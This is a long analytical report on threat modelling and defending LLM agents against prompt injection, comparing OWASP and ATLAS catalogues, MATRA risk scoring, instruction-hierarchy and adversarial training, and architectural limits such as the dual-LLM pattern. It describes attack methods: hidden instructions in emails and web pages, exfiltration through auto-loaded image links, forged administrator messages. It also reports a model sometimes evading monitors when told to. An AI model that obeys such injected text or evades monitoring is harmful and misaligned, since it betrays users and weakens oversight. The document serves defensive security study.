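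STRIDE is also mainly about attackers. Nagaraja and Bahsi put hallucination outside their scope and assumed that the model's output was trustworthy, which is a strong assumption for software that gives medical advice. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system but adds a second list for the parts that contain a model. Its eight entries are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and biases. Shostack intends the list to help analysts find specific threats, so they need not worry about which entry a threat belongs under.

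### Starting from known attacks

Staff at the letting agency are unlikely to guess that a picture in a chat window can send bank details to a stranger, but someone who has read a catalogue of attacks will know to check for it. Catalogues also provide common names for threats. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

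The best-known catalogues come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws. It updated its list for LLM applications in August 2026 and published a separate list for agents in December 2025. SC Media gives the order of the entries in the first list, and the testing firm Giskard (2025) gives it for the second.

| Rank | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
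| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
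| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so the model can do more damage if it makes a mistake or is hijacked. Unbounded consumption means someone can send enough requests to run up costs or overload the system.

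The order of entries changes between editions, so a threat model should record which edition it is based on. The sixth entry was sensitive information disclosure in the edition Nagaraja and Bahsi used and excessive agency in the 2025 edition. It is now unbounded consumption.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, which ranked first, would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, particularly as victims may not notice that an injection caused the damage, but the same explanation could be used to defend almost any ranking that the data failed to support. Excessive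 agency rose from sixth to third, and Michael Bargury of the agent security firm Zenity calls it the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It is organised by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or moving data out, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 by May 2026 (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*), and MITRE now publishes a new release every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for sorting techniques by maturity. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, while "realized" ones have appeared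 in real attacks. An analyst who is short of time can start with the realized techniques.

ATLAS can also help a defender decide where to intervene. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and to look for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint should disrupt more attacks than blocking a technique that attackers can easily replace.

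No single catalogue is complete. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that three of the ten OWASP entries they used, including excessive agency and the mishandling of output, had no direct equivalent in ATLAS. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) found in *SoK* that OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications had no dedicated category for agent memory or for messages between agents, both of which are in the agentic list. Catalogues also lag behind new attacks, which have to happen before anyone can catalogue them.

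A more basic problem is that the rankings describe LLM applications in general, while an analyst needs to know about a specific application. Improper output handling is last on the 2026 list, yet EchoLeak depended on it.

### Starting from the harm

Impact-led analysis starts with outcomes that the owner would find unacceptable and works back to what could cause them. Its main advantage is that it limits how much the analyst has to examine. Few of the 167 combinations in the medical system lead to an unacceptable outcome, and an analyst who starts from those outcomes can concentrate on the combinations that do. It also treats accidents and attacks alike, since a corrupted database costs the owner money in either case. Its weakness is that the analyst won't investigate harms that nobody thought of at the start.

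*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's general risk assessment guide into a four-stage method for agents.

1. **System analysis.** The analyst collects the design documents, code and settings, draws a data flow diagram with trust boundaries, and lists the assets.
2. **Impact assessment.** The analyst picks the threat sources (such as competitors, customers or accidents) that have a credible motive and a way in. Accidents, of course, need no motive. For each asset, the owner then rates how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the business. Low means a quick recovery, moderate means noticeable losses and some effort to recover, and high means major disruption with a long or impossible recovery. The analyst turns the ratings into impact scenarios, each of which names an asset, the property lost and the resulting harm.
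3. **Attack trees.** The analyst breaks each scenario down into the ways it could come about, using the diagram and catalogues such as OWASP's and ATLAS.
4. **Risk quantification.** The analyst estimates the likelihood of each path and combines it with the impact.

An attack tree is a diagram with the harm at the top and the ways of causing it below. Under the harm are objectives, all of which must succeed. Under each objective are techniques, and under those are vectors, which are specific ways to use a technique against this system. Only one vector per objective has to work. In shortened form, a tree for the theft of customer records is:

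- **Harm:** a customer obtains other customers' records
  - **Objective 1: manipulate the model**
    - Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in an email attachment
  - **Objective 2: get the data out**
    - Through a tool: a network command in the shell, or an email
    - Through formatted output: an image that loads automatically, or a link that the user has to click

The analyst gives each vector a likelihood $\ell(v)$ of low, moderate or high, which count as 1, 2 and 3. An attacker will choose the easiest vector, so an objective gets the highest rating among its vectors. Every objective has to succeed, so the scenario gets the lowest rating among its objectives:

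$$L = \min_{\text{objectives } o} \; \max_{v \in o} \; \ell(v), \qquad \text{Risk} = L \times \text{Impact}$$

Impact uses the same three numbers, so risk runs from 1 (very low) through 3 (moderate) and 6 (high) to 9 (very high).

### A booking platform, scored

Van hamme and colleagues apply this to an imaginary but realistic deployment. A developer who runs a small online booking business uses OpenClaw on a workstation and gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files, and read and answer customer support emails. It can also query the live database that the website, payment software and reports share. The researchers identify seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of which have high impact.

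In one scenario, a dishonest customer with little technical skill sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent reads the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends the records out. In the default configuration, the attacker is highly likely to achieve both objectives. Likelihood and impact are both rated 3, and multiplied they give a risk of 9.

Running the agent's commands in a container, a sealed-off environment, with no network access leaves the risk at 9, because the rule takes the highest vector and other ways to send out the records remain. The container blocks network commands in the shell, but the messaging tool runs outside it and can still email the records. The agent could also put them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, which the app fetches without a click.

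Van hamme and colleagues reduce the risk to 3 by adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses carrying encoded data. The likelihood that an attacker manipulates the model remains high, because the agent must read customers' emails to do its job. But the likelihood that the attacker gets data out falls to low, and the scenario's overall likelihood is the lower of the two.

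The recipient list can't easily stop this attack, because the attacker is a customer. The list has to include customers so that the agent can answer support emails, but then the agent can also send the stolen records in an ordinary reply. Allowing replies only to the person who wrote in wouldn't help, because that person is the attacker. Letting the agent look up only the records of the customer it is answering might work, since that would prevent the theft at the database.

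The second scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so it cancels paid bookings as well. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund them, and the revenue reports are wrong. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of such a mistake as moderate and the impact as high, which gives a score of 6. The container doesn't help, because the agent needs access to the database. Giving the agent a read-only database account lowers the score to 3.

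A read-only account would also have prevented the agent from carrying out the request. That may be acceptable for an agent that mostly answers questions, but this developer wanted bookings cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues mention that the database could instead hold each change until a person confirms it, which would still let the agent cancel bookings. The person would have to notice the missing condition, or at least that the number of cancelled bookings looked too high. A read-only account helps only if the agent has no other way to log in, and this developer keeps the live database's credentials in a file in the agent's workspace.

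### How a high rating becomes a low one

The fall from 9 to 3 depends on how two ratings are combined into each vector's likelihood. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. Residual success is the chance that the vector works despite the controls in place. Van hamme and colleagues combine the two ratings as follows.

| Capability fit | Residual success low | Residual success moderate | Residual success high |
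|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Moderate** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **High** | Moderate | High | High |

If the fit is high, even an excellent control reduces the likelihood only to moderate. Only the middle row runs from high to low. The dishonest customer has low skill, so the fit is moderate only when a vector requires moderate skill. The result of 3 therefore implies that every way of getting the data out requires moderate skill.

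The score of 3 is debatable, because Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message with instructions in it. If asking the agent to email the records counts as a low-skill vector, the attack's likelihood with the controls in place is moderate, and the scenario scores 6.

A third scenario has a similar problem. A competitor plants an instruction on a web page, and the agent runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that makes 10 billion rows, and the platform goes down. Time limits and checks on each query's expected resource use reduce the risk from 9 to 3. But the competitor has moderate skill, so a low likelihood implies that such a query requires high skill, even though it fits on one line.

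For accidents there is no attacker's skill to compare, so Van hamme and colleagues use the inherent likelihood of the mistake and don't let the resulting likelihood exceed it. A moderate chance of hallucination stays moderate even if nothing would block the bad command, because the lack of a safeguard doesn't make the model err more often. Without this rule, the table above would combine moderate with high to give high, and the accident would score 9.

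The impact rating also involved a choice to give each scenario the highest rating across all threat sources. The owner's assessment rates accidental damage to the database as moderate and deliberate damage as high, so the accident is rated high too. If it were rated moderate, it would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

This is a reason not to read much into a difference between a 3 and a 6, but it doesn't affect the main finding, that a control has to cover the route by which the harm occurs. Van hamme and colleagues write down the rating at each point in the tree, so a reader who disagrees can change one rating and see how the result changes. This makes their assessment much easier to check than an expert's bare statement that the risk is "moderate".

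### What the arithmetic leaves out

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgements and suggest calibrating them with test results or records from running systems. Even with better judgements, multiplying the ratings can put risks in the wrong order, because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only ranks, and high (3) doesn't mean one and a half times as much as moderate (2).

Suppose a moderate likelihood means between 5% and 50% a year, and a moderate impact means a loss of between £10,000 and £100,000. A threat with a 6% chance of costing £11,000 scores $2 \times 2 = 4$, and its expected cost is £660 a year. A threat with a 4% chance of costing £5 million scores $1 \times 3 = 3$, and its expected cost is £200,000 a year. The second threat ranks lower, though its expected cost is about 300 times as high. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) makes the general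 case against such scoring. Because scores aren't proportional to expected cost, the drop from 9 to 3 on the booking platform doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone.

The rule for combining vectors can also mislead. Suppose that an attacker has five independent ways to get data out, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The rule takes the highest of the five, which is still 20%. Van hamme and colleagues recognise that this can understate risk, and they recommend looking at all the vectors as well as the easiest one. Taking the lowest objective can overstate risk. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it works 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%.

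Repeated attempts matter more, I would guess, than either of these in most deployments that read email. An attacker who fails can write again.

If a single hostile email has a 2% chance of working, an analyst might reasonably call that low. A hundred such emails, with independent chances, succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The attempts may not be independent, and the developer might notice a hundred strange emails. But attackers can also learn from their failures. An analyst should therefore ask how many attempts an attacker gets before someone intervenes, and rate the likelihood of success across all of them.

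MATRA's published demonstration covers one agent in one imaginary business. Van hamme and colleagues did not attack a running copy of the agent to check whether the vectors they rated high worked more often than those they rated low. They also say the method may need extending for systems of several agents, since an attack can spread from one agent to the next.

### Measuring a deployment

Measurements could replace some of these guesses. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose metrics that an operator can compute mainly from logs of what an agent did in tests. The simplest is the unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a security policy. Another is the policy adherence rate, the share of individual actions that comply. An agent can look much safer by the second metric than by the first. If it takes ten actions in each of 100 scenarios and commits one violation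 in each of 20 scenarios, its unsafe action rate is 20% and its policy adherence rate is 98%. Anyone reading a vendor's security figures should check which rate the vendor is reporting.

Privilege-escalation distance measures the design instead of its behaviour. The analyst draws a graph $G$ of the stages in the system and how each can influence the next, then finds the shortest path from any untrusted input $u$ to any privileged action $\pi$:

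$$\text{PED} = \min_{u,\, \pi} \; \text{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

At the letting agency, an email goes to the model and the model calls the payment tool, so the distance is 2. If staff must approve payments, that path grows to 3. The agency's score stays at 2 because the assistant can still send emails without approval, and the unchanged score is a useful reminder of that other path. However, every step counts as 1 by default, so an approval that staff click through without reading lengthens the path as much as one they take seriously.

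Other metrics cover what happens after something goes wrong. Time-to-contain is how long it takes to stop an incident. An operator can measure it with drills, such as starting a harmless endless loop. Cost-exploit susceptibility is how much money an attacker could be expected to make the system waste in a given period. The out-of-role action rate is the share of actions outside what the agent's job allows, and it could reveal accidents as well as attacks.

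Models give different outputs on different runs, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each test several times and counting an attack as successful if any run succeeds. This partly addresses the problem of repeated attempts. They also recommend never letting the system under test grade itself and clearing its memory between trials.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest repeating the tests whenever the system changes and blocking any change that raises the unsafe action rate by more than two percentage points. Detecting such a small increase reliably takes many more trials than the 100 per type of attack they give as an example. If the true rate is about 10%, the difference between two sets of 100 trials has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance alone would often trigger the block or hide a real increase. Reducing the margin to two points takes roughly 1,700 trials of each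 version, which may be practical for automated tests but not if people have to judge the results.

### Automating the work, and checking it

All three approaches take time and need someone who understands security, which small firms often lack. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using a language model for much of the threat modelling. The tool would retrieve a system's design documents, requirements and diagrams, along with earlier threat models of similar systems, and write a threat model from them. It would also take in monitoring data from the running system and produce a new version whenever someone added a component. This would address a weakness of threat models, which are out of date as soon as someone connects a new tool.

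Under the proposal, software would automatically check the format of each threat model, test whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, and combine the results into a "health score". A test of related inputs might check that adding a payment tool to the system description does not make existing threats disappear. People would then review the result.

There is little evidence so far on how well language models can do threat modelling. In an early trial, researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked it for a threat model. It referred to the OWASP list and ATLAS, and offered a choice between them. The researchers found this encouraging, but they don't report how many threats it found or missed. Current models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of what such a tool could do now. Even a capable model needs a reviewer who knows what a threat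 model should contain. Shostack recalls a student of his who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

A tool like this is also an LLM-integrated system that reads documents from many sources, so a supplier could hide a sentence in a design document telling the model to leave the supplier's component out of the list of threats. The threat model would then look complete to the firm even though it omitted that component.

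It is hard to say how well these methods find real flaws. Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no agreed benchmark existed for judging threat models, and they planned to build one and then compare their tool with their industrial partner's existing practice. They also cite security researchers who used an informal threat model to plan successful attacks on an application built on ChatGPT. Such a case shows that a threat model can lead people to real flaws, but it can't show how many the threat model missed.

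A fairer test would be to give different teams the same system, with flaws the organisers already know about, and count how many each team finds. Cline's release process would be a good candidate. A team that started with the components would find the flaw if their diagram included the shared file cache, which is easy to leave out. A team with a catalogue would see "supply chain risks" and might check Cline's suppliers instead of its own cache. A team that started with the harm, an attacker publishing an altered version of Cline, would have to list everything the release job reads, including the cache.

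## The case for training models to resist hostile instructions

All of these methods need an estimate of how likely the model is to obey a stranger. Van hamme and colleagues rated this likelihood high for the booking platform and lowered the risk only by closing the routes out. The companies that train models think that training can lower the likelihood too. They also think that firms can deploy a model before it resists every attack, much as they employ people who can be tricked.

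### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that language models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. The paper objects, as Willison (2024) highlighted, to fixing this by having the model refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some of those instructions are harmless and refusing them gives users a worse product. If a tenant's email asks the letting agency to ring after six, the staff want the assistant to take the request into account.

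OpenAI instead trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources by trust. System messages from OpenAI itself come first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and tool results come last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Write $R_0$ for everything the model could possibly answer, and $S_i$ for the answers that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting from the most trusted. Once the model has taken source $i$ into account, the answers still open to it are

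$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i \;\text{ if that leaves at least one answer, and }\; R_i = R_{i-1} \;\text{ if it leaves none}$$

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so while following every instruction ranked above it. Suppose the agency's developer has forbidden the assistant to disclose bank details, and an employee asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to reply with a tenant's bank details. The model should ignore the email's instruction because following it would break the developer's rule.

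The roofer's hidden instruction is harder to reject because the rule, read literally, allows it. A summary can leave out bank details and still describe the roofer's quotation as the best value. To reject the instruction, the model has to infer that someone who asks for a summary wants a fair one, so the hierarchy still depends on the model's judgement.

The natural way to teach a model which instructions take priority is to give it conflicting ones and reward it for following the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is too complicated, which teaches it nothing about whom to obey. A model used as the grader can make mistakes. The model being trained may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, which earns a high reward but makes it useless.

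Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Each task has a trusted instruction and an empty slot for a less trusted message. An attacking model without safety guardrails fills the slot by drafting a message, testing it on the current version of the model in training, and revising it until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times and learns from the scores. In some tasks the request only looks forbidden, as when the developer has said that a password is not confidential, and refusing counts as a failure. The model trained without these tasks had an average helpfulness score of 61% on safety tests, compared with 77% when they were included.

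Training on these toy tasks also made the model better at ignoring commands in tool results. This is some evidence that the model learned whom to obey rather than just what particular attacks look like, which is the distinction Ye and colleagues drew. The evidence isn't conclusive, because attacks in the two settings may use similar wording.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts hostile text into the model's context during training and teaches the model to finish the user's task anyway. *PIPETTE* (2026) lists four versions.

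- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct actions.
- In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses, one correct and one hijacked.
- In distillation, it learns to behave like a teacher model that received the same material without the attack.
- In reinforcement learning, it acts freely and earns a reward if it completes the task without obeying the attacker.

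The choice of objective can weaken the defence. *SecPO* (2026) traces part of the vulnerability of an earlier defended model, Meta-SecAlign, to its objective for preference optimisation. The standard form of that objective is to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)/\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^+)/\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the undefended model. The correct response is $y^+$ and the hijacked one is $y^-$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The objective measures only how far the odds have moved from the undefended model's odds. If the undefended model was 1,000 times as likely to obey the attacker as to do its job, a hundredfold improvement scores very well but leaves the model ten times as likely to obey. *SecPO* proposes training the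 model to match a simulated ideal model instead.

Every version needs a large supply of attacks, and people can't write enough of them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to write attacks. It trains against a group of defending models, roughly as follows.

1. The training software picks a defender and a task, such as answering a question from search results.
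2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result or the body of an email, and a goal for the attack, such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It submits its best version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
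5. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
6. Both models update, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender treated the imitation as its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders to make it look for each one's particular weaknesses.

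OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine business in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red forged data to make its message look like an administrator's and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Supporters of this approach consider this a success because the company found the weakness before a thief did. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scaled up the approach for GPT-6 Astra.

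Under its threat model, GPT-Red can edit one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. A defender trained only against such attacks may be less prepared for an attacker who controls several sources at once.

### Marking and screening untrusted text

Developers can also help the model see which text is untrusted. The "sandwich" defence repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, changes the untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between all the words of a retrieved document. The same year, Wu and colleagues proposed adding a learned vector for the source to each token's embedding, so that the model receives $E(x_i) + r_i$ instead of $E(x_i)$. A word from an untrusted source then has a different embedding from the same word written by the developer, although the model still has to learn to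 act on the difference.

Marking seems to matter less once a model is well trained. Guo and colleagues found that the sandwich defence made their untrained model more robust but slightly less capable. After training, most of the added safeguards they tested improved robustness only a little and reduced capability more, and some reduced both.

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that label text as hostile or harmless, to scan all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context window. They check for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and when they detect an attack, the system adjusts the model's behaviour.

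OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a less hopeful assessment of screening inputs, because the best attacks now resemble the lies people tell each other. In one example, an email follows up on restructuring materials that an employee supposedly flagged at a meeting, lists action items, and claims that the employee's AI assistant is fully authorised to send staff details to a "compliance" system. To catch the email, a classifier would have to detect that this claim is false, and it usually lacks the context to do so.

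Screening outputs avoids this problem because the software only has to recognise a dangerous action, not the lie that led to it. ChatGPT checks any web address it is about to open for information from the conversation. If it finds some, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. Guo and colleagues tested a more general monitor, a second copy of the model that reads the whole conversation and scores from 1 to 5 how well the response follows the hierarchy. The monitor slowed an attacker that was learning from its own failures.

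### Why a fallible model might be good enough

The laboratories start by arguing that limiting what an assistant can read or do makes it less useful. It can't answer tenants without reading emails from strangers, and if it can't act on what it reads, the staff still have to do most of the work.

People who read emails from strangers also get tricked, but firms still let them use email. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so it gives the worker rules, caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a person in the same job would work under. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the goal as an agent that users can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware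 colleague or friend".

The comparison with employees is weak in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same vulnerabilities. An attacker can rehearse on one copy before approaching another, whereas a con artist who fools one employee may have to start again with the next. The laboratories can reply that they can repair every copy too. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker found that an email could make Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks this system had found and gave it to every Atlas user.

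Perhaps the best argument for putting the defence in the model is that users get it whatever they connect the model to. A small letting agency may never configure its permissions properly, but it still gets the model's training. Fine-tuning the model could remove some of that protection.

Supporters also expect the method to improve as models do, because more capable models produce stronger attacks, which make better training material. A laboratory also has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the defending model's private reasoning and spend far more on computing than most of them can.

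### The model as a partly trusted component

Firms rely on spam filters that let some spam through, because they know roughly how often this happens and can tolerate the result. The laboratories think a threat model can treat a language model the same way. The trade publication eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* similarly recommends treating agents as "semi-trusted actors".

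The analyst then needs a failure rate. Suppose that 200 hostile emails a year reach the letting agency's assistant, the model obeys 0.5% of them, and a monitor stops 80% of the attacks that fool the model. These numbers are invented. One attack succeeds every five years on average, and if each costs £5,000, the expected loss per year is

$$200 \times 0.005 \times 0.2 \times £5{,}000 = £1{,}000$$

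An agency that saves £20,000 of staff time a year by connecting a model would accept a smaller expected loss from attacks. If a successful attack could cost £500,000, the same model with the same failure rate would bring an expected loss of £100,000 a year, and the agency should not connect it.

The 80% has to be the monitor's success rate against attacks that have already fooled the model. That rate may be well below its rate against attacks in general, especially if the monitor is a copy of the same model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

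An analyst must also use a failure rate measured under conditions similar to those of the deployment. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card gives separate rates for different kinds of agent and numbers of attempts, with and without extra safeguards, so buyers can look for the combination closest to their own. The analyst should record which model version the rate belongs to and check the rate again after an update. Anthropic based its decision to extend its browser agent from a research preview to all subscribers on one of its paid plans partly on improved results.

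If training reduced the likelihood of manipulating the booking platform's model to low, the theft of customer records would become unlikely even if every route for sending data out stayed open.

Some controls that look separate from the model still depend on it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. The model applies the policy itself, so a hijacked model might not ask. A refund cap enforced by ordinary code would still work, so a threat model should list the two kinds of control separately.

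### What the laboratories concede

None of the laboratories claims in these documents that training alone is enough. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Anthropic considers even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and says that no browser agent is immune.

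Automated attackers also have limits. GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did in a set of fixed scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Anthropic had earlier found that people were consistently better than automated systems at coming up with creative attacks.

The argument also relies on monitoring to catch what training misses, and here the evidence is more awkward. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injection better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. It has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, but an attacker who hijacks a model could give it the same instruction.

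The laboratories also advise users to limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends giving an agent only the data a task needs and keeping it logged out of websites where possible. In February 2026 OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT. This mode can restrict or switch off risky features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*.

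## The case for limiting what a hijacked model can do

The opposing view assumes that some attack will eventually fool the model. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues for it by contrasting language models with databases. A database has a built-in separation between instructions and data, which designers try to add to a language model from outside by training it to rank instructions or by marking some of the text as data. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but he doubts that they will ever rule it out, so he wants designers to limit the damage that the model, an "inherently confusable deputy", can do.

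Designers should assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use its tools. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the letting agency has no right to look up tenants' bank details, so the assistant shouldn't be able to look them up while it handles the stranger's email. Ordinary code should enforce this limit. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests not using a language model for the job.

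Microsoft gives a similar rule of thumb: whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker.

The strongest argument for limiting what a hijacked model can do is that it doesn't rely on an estimate of how often the model fails. For example, a payment tool that can't pay more than £100 has the same limit whether the model obeys one hostile email in a thousand or all of them. The laboratories' case depends on the failure rate not rising while attackers look for new methods.

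### Two rules about combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says an agent is at risk of data theft if it has all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 products and features in which people had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data was sent out, which is the kind of limit David C recommends. But no vendor can do this for a user who combines connectors from several firms.

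Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

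The letting agency's email assistant reads strangers' messages, can open tenants' files and can send email, so it breaks both rules. The agency could let it read only messages from trusted senders, remove its access to the files, or let it send email only to trusted recipients or after a member of staff has checked the draft. Any one of these changes would satisfy both rules.

Suppose the agency blocks every route by which data could leave, including links and images, but lets the assistant edit landlords' records. The trifecta permits this setup because no data can get out, but the Rule of Two forbids it because the assistant can change records. A stranger's email could get the assistant to replace a landlord's bank details with the stranger's own, and the next rent payment would go to the stranger.

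In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule for covering such cases. Posting as simonw in a discussion of that piece, he then objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with no private data can still do harm. If an assistant only reads public enquiries and books viewings, one hostile enquiry could fill the diary with fake appointments. Meta could reply that the diary is a sensitive system, but then the rule works only if someone has recognised that beforehand. Meta says that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or the less serious effects of an injection, such as false statements in an answer.

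Both rules are also blunt. To answer a tenant's question about a deposit, the assistant has to read the email, look up the account and reply, which takes all three properties. Several designs try to make this safer by splitting the agent so that one part reads the email and another decides what to do.

### Splitting the agent in two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All are meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the simplest, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, the model reads each file in a separate call and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the model treats the other files.

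The most influential design is the dual-model pattern, from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes things between them.

If the user requests a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email on the privileged model's instruction, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2, which it displays on the privileged model's instruction. A hostile sentence in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model with the tools. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined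 model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it does.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. Even without such a mistake, an attacker can use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into a website.

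### A request passes through CaMeL

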